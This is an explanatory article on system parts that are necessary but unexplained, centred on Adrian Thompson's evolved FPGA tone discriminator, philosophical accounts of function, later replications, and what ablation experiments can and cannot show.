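# Unexplained functional components in evolved and machine-designed systems

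## What does it mean for a part to be necessary but unexplained?

An unexplained functional component is a part that a system needs in order to work, although nobody can say how it works, what it contributes, or why it is there. Such parts occur mainly in systems that nobody designed piece by piece: living things, circuits and programs found by automated search, and neural networks, whose internal settings are learned from data. Not knowing what a part does makes it hard to predict when it will fail.

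One example is a logic cell in a circuit that Thompson (1997) described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The circuit, which runs on a computer chip, tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A computer at the University of Sussex produced it through 5,000 rounds of trial and selection. The cell computes a signal that none of its four neighbours takes as input, so holding that signal at a constant value should have made no difference. When Thompson did this, leaving alone two other signals that pass through the cell on their way across the chip, the circuit worked much worse. He could only guess at the reason, suggesting possibilities such as interference through the power-supply wiring.

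The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which has small logic cells and connections that software can reconfigure. The search was an evolutionary algorithm, which varies candidate designs, scores them, and builds the next candidates from the best. Thompson's search began with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits, each a complete setting for a block of a hundred cells. A program loaded every candidate onto the real chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored it. The scoring rule, called the fitness function, was roughly the difference between the circuit's average output voltage during one tone and during the other. Because the score measured only the output of the whole circuit, an individual cell could do anything, or nothing, as long as the circuit scored well.

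Ablation means removing or disabling one part of a system to see what changes. Thompson couldn't remove individual cells from a chip, so he ablated them by clamping, which means fixing a part's output at a constant value. A part is necessary if ablating it lowers performance on a stated task under stated conditions. The cell with the dead-end output was necessary for telling those two tones apart on that patch of silicon, at the temperatures of that laboratory, but it might do nothing useful elsewhere. It is harder to determine what a drop in performance after ablation shows about the part's job.

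### Route, role and origin

A necessary part is unexplained if its route, role or origin is unknown. Its route is the chain of causes by which it affects the system's output. Its role is what it contributes to the working of the whole. Its origin is the history of selection or design by which it came to be in the system. Knowing one of these doesn't guarantee knowing the others, so a claim that nobody knows what a part does is clearer if it specifies which is unknown.

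Suppose a plumber closes off a thin pipe that loops out of a boiler. Pressure climbs in the return line, a safety switch trips, and the heating stops. The plumber can follow every step of the failure but doesn't know what the pipe normally does (perhaps it lets out air, perhaps it protects the pump), and nobody remembers who fitted it. A sealed grey box upstairs was there when the family moved in. By switching it off now and then, they have learned that it keeps the bedrooms from overheating at night, but they don't know how. The owner's father added a brass fitting near the tank one winter when the boiler kept cutting out. He tried odds and ends from a box in the garage until the boiler stayed lit, then left the fitting in place. The family knows the fitting's complete history, but not what it contributes or how it works.

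The brass fitting is most like a cell in an evolved circuit. An evolutionary algorithm can save every generation to disk, which leaves an unusually full record of where each part came from, but researchers may still not know how the cell affects the rest of the circuit or what function it serves.

### Two accounts of function

The word "function" is similarly ambiguous. Someone who asks what a part's function is may want to know what the part does for the system or why the system has it. Philosophers of biology have argued about this for half a century, mostly about two accounts.

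Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, began by attacking an assumption shared by Carl Hempel, Ernest Nagel and most other philosophers of the time, that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. Nagel had tied function to necessity. For him, saying that chlorophyll has the function of enabling photosynthesis meant that plants cannot photosynthesise without it. Cummins replied that the left kidney has the function of clearing waste from the blood, yet a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it. This is redundancy, in which several parts can do the same job, so removing one of them shows no effect. A part can therefore have a function without being necessary. Thompson's cell is the reverse case, since it was plainly necessary but nobody could name its function.

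On Cummins's view, functions explain the containing system's ability to do something. The plainest case is an assembly line, which can produce a car because each station can do some simpler task and the tasks come in a certain order. Each worker has many abilities, and the worker's function is whichever of them the explanation of the line draws on. Cummins defines function relative to an analysis *A* of how a system *s* comes to have some capacity. The function of a part *x* in *s*, relative to *A*, is to do *F* just in case *x* can do *F* in *s* and *A* adequately accounts for the capacity of *s* partly by appealing to that ability of *x*.

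Because a part's function depends on the analysis *A*, Cummins has to say what makes an analysis worth having. The heart makes a throbbing noise as well as pumping blood. One could write a true analysis of the circulatory system's capacity to make that noise, and thumping would then count as the heart's function under the definition. Cummins replies that such an analysis explains almost nothing, because a noisy whole made of noisy parts needs little explaining. An analysis is more interesting to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that the organisation of the parts contributes to the explanation. Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree.

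Ablation alone never establishes an unexplained part's function in Cummins's sense. It can show that the circuit fails without the cell, but someone still has to explain what the cell does and how that fits with what the other cells do. There may also be no good analysis to find. If a circuit does not divide into pieces with separate jobs, describing it in terms of functions becomes less apt, and a part could be necessary without having a well-defined role. Finding the route is a separate task, closer to what Cummins calls subsumption, which explains a thing's behaviour directly from general laws, as Archimedes' principle explains why light objects rise in water.

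In a 1973 paper, Larry Wright kept the assumption that Cummins later rejected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), Wright proposed that the function of *X* is *Z* when *X* is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there. Noses hold up glasses, but nobody has a nose for that reason, so holding up glasses is not a function of noses.

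Wright's "because" was very broad. Later philosophers tied it to natural selection. For Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. A longer formula of Neander's, quoted by the philosopher Buller, adds that the effect must have helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce and must have caused selection of the genotype that produces the trait. Millikan's (1989) account, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, also covers tools, words and customs. Very roughly, a thing has the proper function *F* if it is a copy of earlier things that did *F*, and exists because they did *F*. It can also inherit the function from whatever produced it, if the producer's own function was to get *F* done by making things of that sort. Amundson and Lauder, in *Function without purpose*, call this family of views the selected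 effect account and place Millikan and Neander in it as successors of Wright. Millikan denies both the descent from Wright and any overlap with Wright's view, and does not read Wright's "because" as a claim about history.

If a part's function depends on its history, the part can have a function it fails to perform. A can opener that can't open cans is still a can opener, and a diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump. Cummins's definition doesn't allow this, because it requires a part to be able to do a thing for that thing to be its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heart with a hole in its septum that can't keep enough blood moving. Under Cummins's definition, that heart lacks the function, a result he accepts. Millikan's account has a different problem. If stray molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living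 person, the double's heart would pump normally but have no proper function, because it would have the wrong history.

These differences apply easily to an evolved circuit. Thompson's program copied strings of bits, altered them and favoured the ones that scored well. The whole circuit would get its proper function from its producer, Thompson, because he set up the search to obtain a tone discriminator. A single cell gets its function through copying, so it has one only if its setting is there because the same setting in earlier circuits did something that raised their scores.

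Now imagine a cell that, around generation 1,000, suppressed a stray pulse in the output. Circuits with that setting scored better and left more copies. Later, other cells came to suppress the pulse as well, and the old cell was dispensable. Then, in the very last generation, a mutation elsewhere produced a better circuit that happens to rely on a slight delay which the old cell causes in a neighbouring signal. Clamp the old cell now, and the circuit fails. This is entrenchment, the process by which a part that was once dispensable becomes necessary because later parts have come to depend on it. On Cummins's account the cell's function in telling the tones apart is to delay the signal, since that is what an analysis of the finished circuit would mention. On the selected effect account its function is to suppress the pulse. The delay has had no chance to influence which circuits got copied,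 so it is a useful accident, like the nose under the glasses. (Had the search run for another thousand generations, weeding out circuits that lacked the delay, a selected effect theorist could have counted the delay too.)

Cummins and Millikan would also disagree about two identical circuits if one had evolved and the other had arisen by chance. Any of the random strings at the start of Thompson's search could have matched the final design bit for bit, though the odds were about one in 10^542 for each string. Cummins would give every cell in the chance circuit the same function as the matching cell in the evolved one, while Millikan would say that none of the chance circuit's cells had a function of its own.

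The question rests on a dispute about what selection explains. Cummins argues that whatever puts contractile vacuoles into protozoa does not depend on what the vacuoles do. Freshwater protozoa use these small organs to expel excess water, but marine protozoa, which have the opposite problem, have them too. On his account, mutation alters the genetic plan, and selection only removes some of the plans. One could say the same of an evolutionary search on a chip, where mutations flip bits regardless of their effect and the scores determine only which strings the program copies. The argument seems weaker where changes accumulate. The last string in Thompson's run descended from strings that the program had copied because of their scores, and without that copying the later mutations would have had nothing suitable to alter.

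Investigating a circuit does not require choosing between these accounts of function. Millikan grants that Cummins has captured what it is to function *as* something, in the way that clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle without having rain as their purpose. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, treats Wright's and Cummins's kinds of function as real and distinct. Cummins's account concerns a part's role, while the selected effect account makes function depend on origin. An engineer who wants to know whether a cell will keep working next year needs to know its role, and probably the route by which it affects the circuit, but can do without its history except as a source of clues.

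### Parts that had a designer

These questions seldom arise for a radio or a bridge, because somebody answered them before building it. Kroes, in *Technological Explanations*, describes design as translating the function an object must perform into specifications for the whole and for every part, before the object is built. Thompson explains why human engineers can hardly work otherwise. To design the tone circuit by hand and exploit everything the silicon does, an engineer would have to consider at once the coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it, which nobody can do. Engineers instead break a system into parts that they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the procedure at higher levels. A part's role is therefore decided before the part exists, and its route is usually clear too, because the designer has tried to exclude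 every interaction except the intended ones.

Nanay reports in *Artifact Categorization and the Modal Theory of Artifact Function* that, on the standard view, anyone who wonders about an artifact's function should just ask the designer. Cummins gives the example of a sundial's upright rod. We can explain why the rod is there by saying that it casts a shadow that shows the time, because someone put it there for that reason. If the "sundial" is really a fragment of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, the villagers who tell the time by it are still right about its use, but this explanation of why it is there is false.

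Even for designed things, asking the designer what a part does can give the wrong answer. Cummins points out that a part is there because the designer believed it would do a certain job, and that belief may be wrong. In 1975 Cummins listed complex computers among the things whose real and intended functions are likely to diverge. With his evolved circuit, Thompson could answer questions about the task, the chip and the fitness function, all of which he chose, but he never held even a mistaken belief about what a particular cell was for.

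## Were the unconnected cells in Thompson's evolved circuit ever explained?

The unconnected cells were largely explained in 1999, when Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, concluded that the cells adjust the timing of signals that pass right beside them. The researchers couldn't identify the physical effect responsible. The connected part of the circuit was a bigger puzzle, because its output depends on the length of a pulse even though the circuit seems to do nothing during the pulse. Popular accounts mostly omit the 1999 findings, and they exaggerate what the unconnected cells do.

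### How the circuit evolved

Telling a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone is easy with a clock. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997) describes the obvious design, which counts clock ticks between one peak of the wave and the next and finds ten times as many for the lower tone. Thompson supplied no clock, and no external resistors or capacitors that an engineer might use to time or filter the input. The search could use only a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the periods of the two tones are roughly a hundred thousand times longer. *Evolving A Conscious Machine* (Taubes, 1998) compares the task, which many people thought was impossible, to telling a year from a decade with only the second hand of a watch, and without counting.

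Each cell can compute a simple logical function of the signals from its four neighbours while passing a signal straight across from one neighbour to another. Eighteen bits per cell set the function and the routing. In every generation, the program copied the best of the fifty bit strings unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents picked by rank, so that the top string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. It spliced two parents together with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring.

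To score a circuit, an analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone and produced a reading, *i*. Thompson then combined the ten readings:

fitness = 1/10 × | *k*₁ × (sum of *i* over the five 1 kHz tones) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* over the five 10 kHz tones) |

Here *k*₁ is 1/30730.746 and *k*₂ is 1/30527.973. The vertical bars (absolute value) mean that it doesn't matter which tone gets the high output.

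Thompson chose the odd-looking constants so that a circuit that only connects its input to its output, as a plain wire would, scores zero. Such a circuit gives slightly different readings for the two tones because of small effects in how the integrator adds up square waves. When he set both constants to 1, this difference gave these useless circuits a nonzero score, and the search got stuck on them. He measured the difference and set the constants to cancel it. He had also tried a cruder score, which registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those runs failed, apparently because very small improvements did not change the score.

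The best of the first fifty circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 650, the output stayed mostly high for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone, and by generation 1,100 it was almost perfectly steady for the 1 kHz tone. The search then moved away from this partial solution. At generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and the waveforms became stranger for another thousand generations. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally sits at one extreme or the other. The gates in these circuits were connected in loops, with no clock to give them time to settle, so they also produced many voltages in between.

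Some time before generation 2,800 the output reversed, becoming low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. This did not lower fitness, because the fitness function used an absolute value. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one, a more or less arbitrary choice. The run lasted two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests.

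### What clamping showed

Thompson first simplified the circuit on paper. He traced every path through wires and cells that eventually reached the output and removed the rest. He assumed that any input to a cell could affect that cell's output, even if the cell's logical function ignores the input, because nobody knows exactly how these gates behave in unclocked loops. About half the cells and wires remained. The cells he removed had no direct or indirect connection to the output, even under this assumption.

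He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could clamp all at once without harming the circuit. A program did most of the work:

1. Pick a cell at random and fix its output at 0 or 1, also at random.
2. Measure the circuit's fitness, with longer tests than evolution had used.
3. If the fitness has fallen, release the cell. Otherwise leave the clamp in place.
4. Pick another cell and repeat, so that the harmless clamps accumulate.

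The automatic search went wrong in the extreme top-left corner of the array. Clamping any one of several cells there reduced fitness by less than the measurement noise, so the program left each clamp on. Together, the clamps made the circuit noticeably worse. For example, if the tests can't detect a loss smaller than 1 per cent, six clamps that each reduce fitness by half a per cent will all pass, even though they reduce it by 3 per cent in total. So Thompson ran the search several times and then settled the doubtful cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a new clamp had introduced an occasional spike. The boundary of the working core in that corner therefore depends partly on his visual judgement.

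A core of 32 cells remained. Some of them, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no path to the output, and he had already crossed them out on paper. Yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse.

How much performance worsened depended on the cell. Clamping one of the grey cells at the top left had only a small effect, either unwanted pulses in the output or a slight delay before the output switched when the tone changed. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right, the one with the dead-end output and two live signals running through it, caused severe failure.

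### Heat, cold and another patch of silicon

During evolution, the chip's casing was at about 31 °C, give or take five degrees. Thompson tested the finished circuit at that temperature on frequencies that had not been used during evolution. The output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies it flickered between the two voltages, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. Both of the original tones were well outside this range.

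Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C by putting a 60-watt light bulb near it, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Each change shifted the range of frequencies at which the output switched over. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts when the chip was hot, and the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts when it was cold. He thought no more could reasonably be expected, since the circuit's only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

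The grey cells also raised the possibility that the circuit depended on subtle interactions between neighbouring bits of silicon, in which case it might work only on the exact patch where it had evolved. Thompson loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been the fittest lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect. After 100 more generations, performance on the new patch was perfect again. When he moved that new population back to the original region, its fittest circuit also got worse, and a different one worked perfectly.

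A loss of 7 per cent is evidence against the idea that the circuit relied on an unusual flaw in one spot. But Thompson reports no clamping search at the new position, so it isn't known whether the same grey cells mattered there. Some of his other circuits were more sensitive. According to Taubes, a few came to depend on the activity of the desktop computer running the search, and one failed in a public demonstration after Thompson slightly changed the program.

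### The 1999 analysis

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson that he didn't have "the faintest idea" how the circuit worked. His best guess was that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the input, which interfered with the original. He couldn't easily check this because the chip allowed only digital readings of its cells. Layzell was building a circuit board that would let them measure every component with analogue instruments.

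By the time Thompson and Layzell published their analysis two years later, they had dropped the guess about interfering copies. They had started by treating the circuit as an ordinary digital one. That description had to be incomplete, because several of the circuit's loops break the rules of digital design, but the output switched cleanly between high and low, so a logic diagram seemed worth drawing. They divided the diagram into three parts, A, B and C.

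Parts A and B contain many gates in which one input can settle the result alone. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. Whenever the tone is in the high half of its wave, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. All their gates settle at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds and stay there until the input goes low again. Part C is built around a switch that passes on one of two signals. While B is settled, the switch selects C's own output, which returns through a loop after about 9 nanoseconds, so C normally holds its last value. The output of the whole circuit comes from this loop.

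For half of every cycle, then, nothing should be happening. The odd thing is that this is the half that matters. Thompson and Layzell found that the output changes only when the input falls from high to low, and that a single high pulse is enough to set it. A short pulse makes the output high, a long one makes it low, and the correct level appears within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The length of the low stretches makes no difference. A high pulse lasts 500 microseconds in the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds in the 10 kHz tone. (The online text of the analysis prints "ms" for both figures, which can't be right, because a full cycle of the slower tone takes only one millisecond.)

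No gate switches for 50 or 500 microseconds, yet a fifth of a microsecond later the output depends on how long the gates were still.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and tried several ways of detecting activity in the circuit during a pulse. Its power consumption fell to the idle level. They also routed internal signals, one at a time, to an external pin. This sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working, but they could still observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was telling pulses apart, and they saw no activity. Very short pulses might have been circulating and dying out before they reached the pin, so they built a detector for such pulses from two cells on the chip. It found none in any loop.

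They also tried to reproduce the circuit outside the FPGA. They simulated it in software with a wide range of delays and stray capacitances, and they built a version from separate chips, with the gates made in the same way and the relative delays imitated. Neither copy distinguished the two tones or showed any sustained activity during a pulse. The circuit's timekeeping seemed to depend on a property of the FPGA itself.

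Thompson and Layzell found a better clue in one of the circuit's ancestors, the first in the run to respond to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and afterwards oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits were identical on a logic diagram. The mutations between them included changes to which neighbour a cell took an unused input from, which should have no effect in a digital circuit. The ability to tell the tones apart must therefore have begun with a change in the chip's physical arrangement that left the logic as it was. The wiring of the loops hadn't changed either, which was further evidence against circulating pulses.

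The final circuit contains something very similar. When the input falls, part A leaves its fixed state and begins to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse. The difference appears within the first 100 nanoseconds, and parts B and C turn it into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second step well enough to simulate it. The step depends critically on how long the signals take to get from A to B and C.

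The grey cells all lie on the path of those signals or immediately next to it. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in their simulation, the effects resembled those of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. They concluded that these cells fine-tune delays that the circuit is particularly sensitive to.

On this explanation, the grey cells keep certain signals arriving at the right moment for B and C to use them. The evidence is indirect. It consists of the cells' locations and a similarity between two kinds of damage, and Thompson and Layzell report no measurement of a delay before and after clamping. But the explanation fits the faults described in the 1997 paper rather well, because stray pulses and late switching are about what one would expect from slightly mistimed signals.

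How the grey cells affect the circuit is known only in outline. Clamping one alters a nearby delay, which disrupts the way B and C respond to A's oscillation. It isn't known how a cell changes the delay of a signal it isn't connected to, though it could be through stray capacitance, the power supply or something else. The bottom-right cell may be a different case, because live signals run through it as well as past it, so a disturbance inside it wouldn't have far to travel. Thompson and Layzell don't discuss that cell separately. They report that clamping grey cells in general makes the output go wrong occasionally and briefly, which is milder than the severe failure the earlier paper described for the bottom-right cell. Why that cell mattered so much more than the others is unclear. They used the circuit's ancestors to study the timing mechanism and don't report when, or in what order, the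 grey cells became necessary.

Part A is less well understood. Something must change slowly during a pulse, while all the gates are still, so that A starts oscillating differently after a long pulse than after a short one. Thompson and Layzell ruled out hidden activity in the circuit, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate stays temporarily between its two states. One guess was that charge slowly moves into or out of some unidentified stray capacitance, but they weren't sure. They did argue that the circuit would stay reliable over long periods, because every high half-cycle resets it to the same logical state. By 1999, the main mystery had shifted from the unconnected cells to part A, a group of cells with ordinary connections whose logic Thompson and Layzell could write down in full.

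### The popular version

Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) tells the best-known version of the story. In this version, the chip used only 37 of its hundred cells. Five of the 37 had no connection to the rest, yet when Thompson disabled any one of them, the chip could no longer tell the tones apart. The article says that the five probably acted through magnetic fields and that nobody had "the foggiest notion" how the circuit worked.

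Both Sussex papers contradict the "any one" claim. In the first, Thompson found that clamping one grey cell made the circuit fail severely, while clamping a grey cell at the top left made it slightly unreliable or slightly slow. In the second, he and Layzell describe occasional brief errors. Magnetic fields were one of the early guesses. Thompson suggested electromagnetic coupling in his first paper, and Taubes reported it as the most likely explanation in 1998. By 2007, the explanation based on signal delays had been in print for eight years.

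The exaggeration may have started with a small ambiguity. Davidson wrote in 1997 that if Thompson disconnected the five cells, the circuit "stopped working". That is reasonable if it means all five together, since disabling the bottom-right cell alone severely impaired the circuit. Ten years later, Damn Interesting reported that disabling any one of the cells caused the same failure.

The number 37 probably comes from the same source. Davidson counted 32 cells as essential to the circuit and then added "a further five" that had no logical purpose, which makes 37. But Thompson obtained his 32 by clamping every cell he could clamp without harm and counting the rest. He couldn't clamp the grey cells without harm, so the 32 must already include them. Taubes, who visited Thompson in Sussex, likewise reports that 68 cells could be held constant and that some of the 32 in use seemed to be unconnected.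 If the circuit had needed 37 cells, only 63 could have been held constant. The right total is therefore 32, and if Davidson was also right that there were five grey cells, 27 of the 32 had a path to the output.

Taubes overstates how fragile the circuits were. He writes that they all failed if the temperature changed by a few degrees or if Thompson loaded them onto another chip of the same type. But the tone discriminator worked perfectly over a range of ten degrees and made small errors some way beyond it. According to Thompson and Layzell, it performed worse on a different chip.

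People who say that nobody fully understands Thompson's circuit are repeating what Thompson and Layzell wrote in 1999. The popular version wrongly places the mystery in the unconnected grey cells, the part Thompson and Layzell came closest to explaining.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

For about twenty years, it was difficult to check whether another run would produce such cells. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, explain that Xilinx had discontinued the family of chips Thompson used. Those chips were unusual because Xilinx had published what every configuration bit did. Manufacturers later stopped documenting the format and began to encrypt it, so researchers could no longer do this kind of experiment at the level of individual bits. It became possible again in 2015, when outsiders demonstrated that they had worked out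 the complete format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40.

Whitley and colleagues used 96 logic blocks on that chip, in a column six wide and sixteen high, again without a clock. They began with two tasks simpler than telling tones apart. In the first, the circuit had to make its output voltage swing up and down as much as possible. In the second, it had to produce pulses at a set frequency, and the fitness function was 1/|*f* − *n*|, where *f* is the target frequency and *n* the measured one. The second search reached its target after about 75 generations, although the finished circuit's frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz.

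The evolved oscillator depended heavily on the chip it had evolved on. Whitley and colleagues loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a very different frequency, around 30 kHz. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to zero. After they cooled it in a refrigerator at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start behaving normally. Thompson's loss of 7 per cent was much smaller, but he had moved his circuit to another region of the same chip, and its task was different. Some variation between chips is expected. Even a simple oscillator that Whitley and colleagues designed by hand, a ring of blocks passing a signal along, ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz on four supposedly identical chips.

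They report no clamping search, so we can't tell from their paper whether their circuits contained any grey cells. They also switched off each block's ability to pass a signal straight through to its neighbour, because this is complicated to do on the iCE40. A cell like the one at the bottom right of Thompson's circuit, with live signals crossing it on their way elsewhere, therefore couldn't have evolved, although grey cells that merely sit beside a sensitive path still could have.

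In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still trying to recreate the tone discriminator, which takes much longer to evolve. Meanwhile, *Circuit Shorts*, a column in the electronics magazine Elektor, invited readers to try the same thing with the new open-source tools. In 2022 *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reported a tone discriminator that had evolved on an iCE40. The experiment copied Thompson's by mapping the structure of his chip onto the modern one, and it could reconfigure the chip at more than 130 times the rate of earlier approaches. The abstract does not mention a clamping search or unconnected cells.

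*BitstreamEvolution*, the software from Whitley's group, is free to use, but its documentation lists only fitness functions that count pulses, reward variation in the output, or combine the two. A user would have to write a new fitness function to evolve a tone discriminator. Whitley (2024) returned to the subject in a doctoral dissertation, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry*.

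The replications show that a search on a modern chip can still produce circuits that depend on their surroundings, and that Thompson's task can be solved again. They don't yet show whether this kind of search regularly produces cells that are necessary but unconnected, or whether such cells were peculiar to one run in Sussex. A first check would be to clamp each of a hundred cells once to 0 and once to 1, which would take less than seventeen minutes at Thompson's five seconds per test. This would detect a cell like the one at the bottom right, but probably not the ones at the top left, whose effects were so faint that Thompson had to sit and watch for them.

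## What does removing a part prove?

Removing a part can prove only that the part is necessary under the conditions of the test. If a machine stops doing Y without part X, then X often does Y, but not always. A washing machine stops draining without its pump, which drains the water. It also stops draining without its fuse, because the pump then has no power.

In 1961, the British psychologist Richard Gregory objected to inferring a part's function from what happens when it is removed. A radio may howl when someone takes out a resistor, a component that limits the flow of current, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling. Gregory had in mind neurologists who saw a new symptom after damage to part of the brain and concluded that the part had been suppressing the symptom. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, he explained that removing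 a part leaves a different machine, in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed.

The resistor's role might, for instance, be to hold an amplifier at its proper working level. Without it, the amplifier could become so sensitive that it picks up its own output and repeatedly magnifies it, producing a howl. Some radios also contain components whose only job is to stop this kind of feedback, and removing one of those would produce the same howl. The howl therefore shows that the missing part affected the loudspeaker's output, but not how it did so or what the part contributed.

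### One transistor at a time

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of brain research to the 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. The 6502 ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a close variant ran the Atari game console. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Software could then simulate every transistor as the chip ran a game.

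Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each one's input high, which left it permanently switched on. They then started *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall* and checked whether the system got far enough to draw the first frame. For 1,565 transistors, the damage stopped none of the games, and for 1,560 it stopped all three. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

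Jonas and Kording reject the idea that any of the 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors belong to small general-purpose circuits, such as adders, which add binary digits, and no circuit on the chip is specific to *Donkey Kong*. Probably only that game happened to use an instruction or a number that depended on the transistor before reaching its first frame. Other games, or a longer test, would produce a different list. The researchers left out a fourth game, *Asteroids*, because it didn't reliably produce images. If it had worked, some of the 186 might have been necessary for two games.

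Neurologists have a stricter test, the double dissociation. If damage to one region disrupts ability A but not B, and damage to another disrupts B but not A, they conclude that the two abilities are independent and assign one to each region. Two transistors, one needed only for *Donkey Kong* and the other only for *Space Invaders*, would pass this test, but the conclusion would be false.

The 1,565 transistors that seemed dispensable are no easier to interpret. Some may belong to circuits that none of the games used before the first frame. Others may already have been on whenever their state mattered, so forcing them on changed nothing.

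Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have controlled the program the processor ran, for example by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation. If damaging a part disrupts only addition, that is a good clue to the part's role. They also note that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Ablation is therefore more useful for testing a specific idea about what a part does than for coming up with one.

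### Removing parts in combination

Disabling parts one at a time has another weakness, which a much smaller machine can show. Suppose a portable radio has two batteries, A and B, and either one can run it alone. A little motor, C, turns a decorative dial and puts a hum into the loudspeaker. A filter, D, takes the hum out again. The score is the percentage of words that a listener catches. With four parts there are sixteen possible subsets:

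| Batteries in place | C and D in place | Only C | Only D | Neither C nor D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Only A | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Only B | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The complete radio scores 100. Removing A, B or C alone doesn't change the score, but removing D, the filter, lowers it to 40. A researcher who removed one part at a time would report that the filter is the only necessary part.

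That report would be true and thoroughly misleading. The batteries look dispensable only because they are redundant, and without both of them the radio is dead. The filter is necessary only because the motor is there. Take out the motor as well and the score returns to 100. Anyone who used the one-at-a-time results to simplify the radio would discard A, B and C together and be left with a silent box containing a filter. (Thompson's search, in which the harmless clamps accumulated, would have kept one battery.)

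Brains can behave like the motor and the filter. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes the Sprague effect. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs sight, and further damage to a structure called the superior colliculus on the other side partly restores it. Someone who saw only the effect of the first injury might conclude that the lost sight depended entirely on the damaged cortex.

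The table also gives a way to measure how much two parts depend on each other. Write *v*(*S*) for the score when only the parts in the set *S* are in place. The marginal importance of a part *i* is what it adds to a set that lacks it, *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*). The interaction between *i* and *j* is the amount by which the marginal importance of *i* changes when *j* is present too:

*I*(*i*, *j*) = *v*(*S* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*)

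Here *S* is the set of other parts that stay in place throughout. An interaction of zero means that removing both parts lowers the score by exactly the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. For the batteries, with C and D in place, the interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −100. A negative number means that the parts can at least partly substitute for each other. For the motor and the filter, with both batteries in place, the interaction is 100 − 40 − 100 + 100 = +60, because the filter adds 60 points more when the motor is present.

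Two parts can have a positive interaction because one cancels harm done by the other, as with the motor and the filter, or because each is useless alone, as with a plug and a socket. The individual scores distinguish these cases. Removing both the plug and the socket is as bad as removing either one, but removing both the motor and the filter does no harm. The interaction also depends on which other parts are present. Without batteries, the interaction between the motor and the filter is zero.

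Zavaglia and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, working out each part's contribution correctly requires testing every combination of intact and damaged parts. A system of *n* parts has 2ⁿ combinations, so eight parts have 256 and the hundred cells in Thompson's array have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even testing only pairs of parts in the 6502 would take more than six million runs for each game.

A full table can be used to calculate each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average amount the part adds to the score when it goes in, taken over every possible order of adding the parts to an empty case. In the radio, each battery gets 45, the filter gets 25 and the motor gets −15, which add up to the full score of 100. These values are a better guide than the one-at-a-time results because they reflect the batteries' contribution and the motor's harm. But a researcher with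 only these numbers would still not know that A supplies power.

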